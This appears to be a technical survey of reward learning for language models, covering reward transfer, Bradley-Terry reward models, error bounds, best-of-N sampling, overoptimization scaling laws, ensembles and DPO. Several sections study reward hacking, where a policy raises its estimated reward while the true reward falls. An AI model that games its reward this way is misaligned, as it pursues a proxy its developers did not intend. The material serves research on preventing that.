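The obvious way to transfer a reward is to estimate it in the source environment, where the demonstrator acted, and then plan with it in the target environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares this two-stage method with one that solves both problems together. The two environments can differ in their transitions, discount factor and noise level.

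Both methods fix the average reward of an anchor policy in each state. This convention is harmless within one environment, but when the learned reward is transferred to another, it becomes an assumption about the person's actual rewards. For instance, the commuter's anchored reward is zero everywhere, which is wrong in the city where trains are always early. If the anchor is wrong, both methods converge to the same wrong reward, so the comparison between them concerns only estimation error.

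The two-stage method has an extra source of error because a fitted value function rarely satisfies the source environment's Bellman equation exactly, and the discrepancy carries over into the estimated reward. If the equation is off by 0.1 for one action, the error passed to the target problem is of the same order. Solving the two problems together adds a correction to the target equation that cancels this error to first order, similar to the correction term in the confidence intervals of van der Laan and colleagues. Errors from estimating the transitions in either environment remain under both methods.

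Hao and colleagues bound the mean squared error of the target action values by the sum of a term of order 1/√n₁ and a term of order 1/√n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of source and target transitions. The loss from using the resulting policy is at most a constant times the square root of this sum, so halving the bound on the loss takes 16 times as much data from both environments. The guarantee requires the true value functions to be among the candidate functions and the source data to cover states that the optimal target policy visits. The main analysis also treats the demonstrator's choice probabilities as known.

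The methods were tested in a sepsis simulator with 128 states and eight treatment combinations, using 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. At the lowest noise level, solving the problems together reduced the mean squared error of the state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss from using the policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. At two higher noise levels, this loss fell from 0.0595 to 0.0570 and from 0.0554 to 0.0546.

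A third method started from the two-stage solution and learned a correction to it. Its mean squared reward error was 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the two-stage method and 4.8 for the joint method. Yet its policy lost 0.168, the same as the joint method's policy. Most of the extra reward error came from a poor estimate for the no-treatment action, which affected every recovered reward because that action was the anchor.

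## How reward models used in practice depart from the theory

The worked examples use a few features, all known in advance. The reward model behind a chatbot has thousands, and its developer usually learns them from the same comparisons used to set their weights. The policy then moves away from the responses that people compared. The error bounds cover neither the learned features nor this shift, so most of the evidence about these reward models comes from experiments.

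### Turning a language model into a reward model

A language model converts a prompt x and a response y into a vector of a few thousand numbers, from which its last layer predicts the next token. To build a reward model, the developer replaces that layer with one that outputs a single number,

r(x,y) = θ·h_w(x,y),

where h_w(x,y) is the vector and w stands for all the parameters that produce it. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, fit this reward in the standard way, by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model. If w stays fixed, h_w is a known feature map and training is the logistic regression already described. With one prompt and one response, H is 1, so the labels determine the reward up to a function of the prompt.

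Training usually changes w too. For example, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) fine-tune every parameter of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. When w changes, the loss is no longer convex, and the usual standard errors become misleading because the features depend on the labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 labelled pairs and 10,000 candidate features, each of which favours one response in every pair at random. The feature that agrees with the labels most often will match about 56% of them. Logistic regression on that feature alone gives a weight of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, so an uninformative feature gets a weight almost four standard errors from zero. One remedy is to learn w from half of the comparisons and refit θ on the other half. The bound then applies to the second fit if the true reward is linear in the learned features.

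Much of the feature map seems to come from the original language model. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several language models and preference datasets. On mathematics, the choice of dataset made no clear difference, but reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is good at mathematics, beat even those built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a model ten times larger.

### The comparison bound with realistic numbers

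Suppose h_w is fixed and has 4,096 entries, the log holds 100,000 comparisons, and rewards differ by at most 5. The inverse of the logistic curve's smallest slope is 2 + e⁵ + e⁻⁵, or about 150, and √(4,096/100,000) is about 0.20. Ignoring its constant, the bound of Zhu and colleagues is the product of these two numbers, about 30. It limits the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward differences over the logged pairs, but this error can't exceed 10 anyway, because the true and estimated differences both lie between −5 and 5. The bound falls to 10 at about 930,000 comparisons and to 1 at about 93 million.

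The corresponding bound for the policy is even looser. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) multiply the reward bound by a coverage factor. Without a ridge penalty, this factor is 1/√λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ and x is a logged feature difference. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the 4,096 eigenvalues add up to at most 4, so the smallest is at most 1/1,024 and the factor is at least 32. The bound on the policy's loss then exceeds 900, although no policy can lose more than 5.

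The bound treats every comparison as if the rewards differed by 5, so these numbers are not evidence of a bad reward model. If rewards for the same prompt instead have a standard deviation of 1, differences above 5 are very rare and the average slope is about 0.18. The large-sample formula then predicts an error of about 0.48, less than a sixtieth of the bound.

Whether an error of 0.48 matters depends on what the developer does with the reward model. Suppose the developer trains a policy to maximise the estimated reward while keeping its Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference policy, the language model before this training, below K. Suppose also that the logged responses come from the reference policy and that their features follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance V. Shifting the average feature vector by s then costs a divergence of at least ½sᵀV⁻¹s. The shift with the highest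 estimated reward raises the true reward by

ρ√(2K),

where ρ is the correlation between estimated and true rewards across the reference policy's responses. A developer who knew the true reward would gain √(2K). An error of 0.48 in reward differences corresponds to 0.34 for single responses, which makes ρ equal to 1/√(1 + 0.34²), or 0.95. The developer therefore gets 95% of the possible gain from a dataset for which the theorem guarantees nothing.

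A real reward model could do much worse, because this calculation assumes known features, Bradley-Terry labels and pairs drawn from the reference policy. The bound is about 30 in either case, so developers have to test reward models to judge them.

### Why a small test error can go with a bad policy

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain kind of flawed response 0.1% of the time. The reward model rates these responses highest, although they are the worst, and ranks all others correctly. It makes mistakes only on pairs with exactly one flawed response, which are 0.2% of pairs drawn from the reference policy, so its test accuracy is 99.8%.

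Now suppose the developer uses best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. It returns a flawed response whenever any of the N is flawed. The chance of this is 1.6% for N = 16 and 63% for N = 1,000.

Best-of-N sampling makes any response at most N times as likely as under the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average absolute reward error on the returned responses is therefore at most √N times the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. A small enough test error guarantees a good result for a given N, but no test error above zero is small enough for every N. The same problem affects any training method that can move far from the reference policy.

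Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured how much a reward model's accuracy depends on where the responses come from. They labelled all the response pairs with an existing reward model, which stood in for the true reward. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs from Pythia-2.8B, the language model they planned to train, and pairs from a public dataset of other models' responses.

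| Training pairs from Pythia | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on the public dataset | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

The reward model in the last row was the most accurate on the public dataset and the least accurate on Pythia's own responses. Reward models with this combination worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the estimated reward rises while the true reward falls.

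### Accuracy and the speed of training

The last column of the table shows the variance of the estimated reward across Pythia's responses to the same prompt, after rescaling all the reward models to a common range. Variance matters because developers train language models by policy gradient, which changes the policy in small steps. Suppose a policy writes each of two responses about half the time, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0.99 and scores gibberish that the policy almost never writes −1. The reward model ranks all three correctly, but the gradient is proportional to the gap between the scores of the two common responses. Training therefore starts 100 times more slowly than it would if the gap were 1.

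Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower limit on training time is ten times larger. The suboptimality bounds in earlier sections have no such term because they assume the analyst finds the best policy exactly, whereas developers often stop training after a few passes through the prompts.

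To test the theory, Razin and colleagues added a sixth reward model, which ranked responses exactly as the true reward does but gave them scores that were closer together. Its variance was 0.111, and it raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Across the six models, the gain in true reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset, and 0.94 with an average of the two.

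The correlation with accuracy is based on only six models, and it is negative partly because one of them is artificial, with perfect accuracy and very low variance. Accuracy did have a benefit, because policies trained with the more accurate models typically reached a given true reward with less divergence from the starting policy. In a second experiment, with four public reward models, the best one depended on which language model Razin and colleagues were training.

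Reward model benchmarks mostly report accuracy. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, became a poor guide as reward models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), by Frick and colleagues, found that the RewardBench scores of top reward models correlated negatively with the performance of the language models trained with them.

Malik and colleagues built its successor from 1,865 prompts, most of them new. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. They found a correlation of 0.87 between the scores of 113 reward models and how well each one selected the best of 16 responses on seven other tests.

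The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, with 17 reward models by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy gradient method. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Decent reward models that matched the policy all raised this average to about 60, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. The trained policy did significantly worse if the reward model had a different base model from the policy or had learned from different prompts, even with some of the highest-scoring reward models.

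Best-of-16 sampling stays fairly close to the model that generated the responses, with a KL divergence from it of at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats. PPO has no such fixed limit, and as it trains the policy, the reward model has to score responses unlike those at the start. A benchmark with fixed responses can't measure the reward model's accuracy on text from a policy that hasn't been trained yet.

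### How far to optimise

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, introduced an experimental design that later studies have copied. A large "gold" reward model replaces human labellers. The researchers train a smaller proxy on its labels, optimise a policy against the proxy and score the policy with the gold model. The gold score first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence K and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

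For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − β log d), where d = √K

and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. A policy with about 7.4 times the best divergence is therefore no better than the starting policy.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also over-optimises, even though it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafailov and colleagues, used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score and found that the same curve fitted them well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in training didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

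Aouad and colleagues ask how the best divergence depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their model, every possible response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ. For any t > 0, a policy with divergence K gains at most K/t + tσ²/2 over the reference policy. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Best-of-16 sampling comes close, with an average gain of 1.8σ against a limit of 1.9σ.

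The number of comparisons separately limits how much a policy can gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the analyst knows nothing about any others. If a fraction p of responses suits a given prompt, a policy can do no better than choose the best of about 2pM responses, which gains at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). With pM = 10,000 this bound is 4.5σ, and a hundred times as many comparisons raise it only to 5.4σ.

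K should be about log(pM) to balance the two limits, so 100 times as many comparisons justify 4.6 more units of divergence. The model doesn't give a starting value for K, because p stands in for how well comparisons on some prompts inform choices on others. If p were the overlap between responses, it would be close to zero for a new prompt, and no gain would be possible.

The theory explains why the true reward stops rising but not why it falls. In the proof that the limit is nearly achievable, the proxy is each response's average reward given the data. The policy's expected true reward then equals its expected estimated reward, so allowing more divergence never lowers the expected true reward. It can fall only if the proxy overrates some responses, as a maximum likelihood estimate can when the data contain few comparisons for them.

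In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied up to 300,000 labels. The proxies chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest average gold score for each M and fitted four curves to these scores. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M 99.0%, √M 80% and M 57%. When noise changed a third of the labels, √(log M) explained 95.1% and log M 95.4%.

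Growth was therefore slow, but the data for the smallest proxy don't show whether it followed √(log M) or log M. None of the four curves levels off, although linear theory predicts that gains approach a ceiling as the reward error shrinks. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each prompt. Adding comparisons for the same prompts could have a different effect. When the reward class is finite, Lee and colleagues bound the squared error of their pairwise method by the sum of two terms, one of which shrinks only as the number of prompts grows.

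### Practical safeguards

Where the theory recommends pessimism, developers usually penalise divergence from the reference policy. In the Gaussian example, the two penalties are closely related. If both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, the average of xxᵀ is 2V. The coverage coefficient of a policy that shifts the average features by s is then

√(½sᵀV⁻¹s) ≤ √K.

Limiting K therefore limits the value error in every direction. This argument fails if the pairs come from other models, as they did for the reward model in the last row of Razin and colleagues' table.

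A divergence penalty mainly controls how far the policy moves. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, adding one raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so stopping training earlier would have worked as well.

Ensembles are closer to the theory. The developer trains several reward models with different random starting values or data, and lowers a response's score when the models' scores for it differ. If the reward were linear in fixed features, the scores obtained by refitting θ on resampled comparisons would differ roughly in proportion to the standard error of the estimated reward.

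Ensemble members can also share mistakes, especially if they come from the same language model and the same labels. Suppose each member's error has a shared part with standard deviation 0.3 and a separate part with standard deviation 0.1. Averaging five members reduces the total error only from 0.32 to 0.30, and their disagreement of about 0.1 greatly underestimates that error. Aouad and colleagues cite a study by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

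Collecting fresh comparisons addresses the cause more directly. In the best-of-N example, a log of 1,000 pairs from the reference policy contains about two that compare a flawed response with an ordinary one. If the developer instead draws 1,000 pairs from the best-of-1,000 policy, about 470 make that comparison, and training on their labels will correct the reward model. Kim and colleagues' theory of on-policy preference learning predicts such gains. In their tests on language models, DPO with fresh comparisons in each round improved steadily and beat DPO on a fixed log.

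They also propose asking for the size of the reward difference instead of a preference, which removes the randomness of the label. This suits settings where another model provides the scores. But they warn that repeated training on one AI labeller's labels can lead to overfitting. Fresh labels don't help if the labeller also prefers the flawed response, because the preference model is then wrong.

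### Reward modelling compared with DPO

Nika and colleagues compare the two-stage method, which fits a reward and then a policy, with DPO. DPO treats

β log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x))

as the reward, where μ is the reference policy and β is the weight of the divergence penalty. The analysis assumes that the true reward is linear in d_R features and that policies are log-linear, meaning that their log-probabilities are linear in d_P features up to a normalising term. Both methods solve their optimisation problems exactly.

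If we ignore coverage, the slope of the logistic curve and the error the penalty itself adds, the error is of order √(d_R/n) for the two-stage method and d_P/(βn) for DPO. A smaller β reduces the error the penalty adds but increases the d_P/(βn) term. Nika and colleagues find that the best compromise is a β of order √(d_P/n), which gives DPO an error of the same order. They conclude that the two-stage method does better when data are scarce or the reward has fewer features than the policy. They expect DPO to do better with plenty of data and a fixed β.

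The last conclusion can't hold when the two methods use the same features. Suppose μ is log-linear with parameters θ_μ. The two-stage method estimates reward weights ω by logistic regression, and the policy that maximises the penalised reward has parameters θ_μ + ω/β. DPO runs the same regression with β(θ − θ_μ) in place of ω, so it finds the same policy as long as no limit on the length of the parameters is binding. The smaller of the two bounds therefore applies to both methods.

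The methods differ when the reward is simpler to describe than the policy. With d_R = 3 reward features, d_P = 1,000 policy features and n = 10,000 comparisons, √(d_R/n) is 0.017 and √(d_P/n) is 0.32. The gap may be small for single responses and larger in problems with several steps, where the policy also has to encode a plan. Nika and colleagues extend the comparison to multi-step problems with deterministic transitions.

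If no linear reward is exactly right, the two-stage bound gains a term 2ε, where ε is the largest error of the best linear reward. DPO's bound gains the smaller of 2ε and a multiple of β times the divergence between the best log-linear policy and the policy that is optimal for the true reward with the penalty. Nika and colleagues argue that reducing β as the data grow can make DPO's extra term vanish, provided that the divergence stays bounded.

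The divergence doesn't stay bounded in the earlier example, where the true rewards for answers of one, two and three pages are 0, 1 and 0.5 and the only feature is length. As β shrinks, the truly optimal policy concentrates on two pages, which no log-linear policy in length can do if μ picks each length equally often. The divergence then grows like 1/β, so β times the divergence doesn't vanish. With equal numbers of the two kinds of comparison, both methods estimate a reward of 0.22 per page, so for small β their policies choose three pages and lose 0.5 in reward. DPO can avoid this error with richer policy features, but a reward model could use those features too.

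### Rewards from supervised demonstrations

Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune a language model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. This supervised fine-tuning maximises the log-probability of each demonstrated token. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is also a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and together they determine the next state. If we read the model's scores for the next token as soft action values, each token's log-probability is a reward for it, up to potential shaping. Developers can therefore get a reward for every token from the fine-tuned model without preference labels.

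This reward is of little use for further training as it stands. Maximising it with an entropy bonus returns the same fine-tuned model. Without the bonus, the best policy always gives the fine-tuned model's most probable response, and short responses have an advantage because log-probabilities are never positive. Li, Vu and colleagues therefore subtract from the reward the log-probabilities of a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning. In an arithmetic example, the resulting reward was low at the digit where they had inserted a mistake.

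After the subtraction, the reward measures how much a response's log-probability changed during the second half of training. If the checkpoint and the final model both reflected the demonstrator's true reward, their difference would be pure shaping and carry no information about that reward. Suppose the final model gives three responses probabilities of 70%, 28% and 2%, and the checkpoint gave them 65%, 34% and 1%. The new rewards are 0.07, −0.19 and 0.69, so the response that the demonstrator is least likely to write has the highest reward.

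The paper proves that the error in the recovered reward is at most 1/m times a measure of how far the policy's behaviour is from the demonstrator's, where m measures the curvature of a penalty on the reward. The equivalence with supervised fine-tuning assumes the penalty has no curvature, so the theorem doesn't apply to the reward the method uses. The proof also assumes that the penalty's gradient is zero at the true reward, which holds for a squared penalty only if the true reward is zero.

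If an update to the trained policy raises the estimated total reward, the true total rises by at least the estimated gain minus 2H times the largest error for any token, where H is the number of tokens in the response. For a 500-token response with errors of up to 0.01 per token, the amount subtracted is 10, so an estimated gain below 10 doesn't guarantee that the true total rises.

The experimental results are more encouraging. Li, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further with the recovered reward on the same prompts. These models consistently outperformed the versions that were only fine-tuned on instruction-following tests. The extra training used a divergence penalty and other standard stabilising methods, which may have kept the policies away from responses that the recovered reward overrates.
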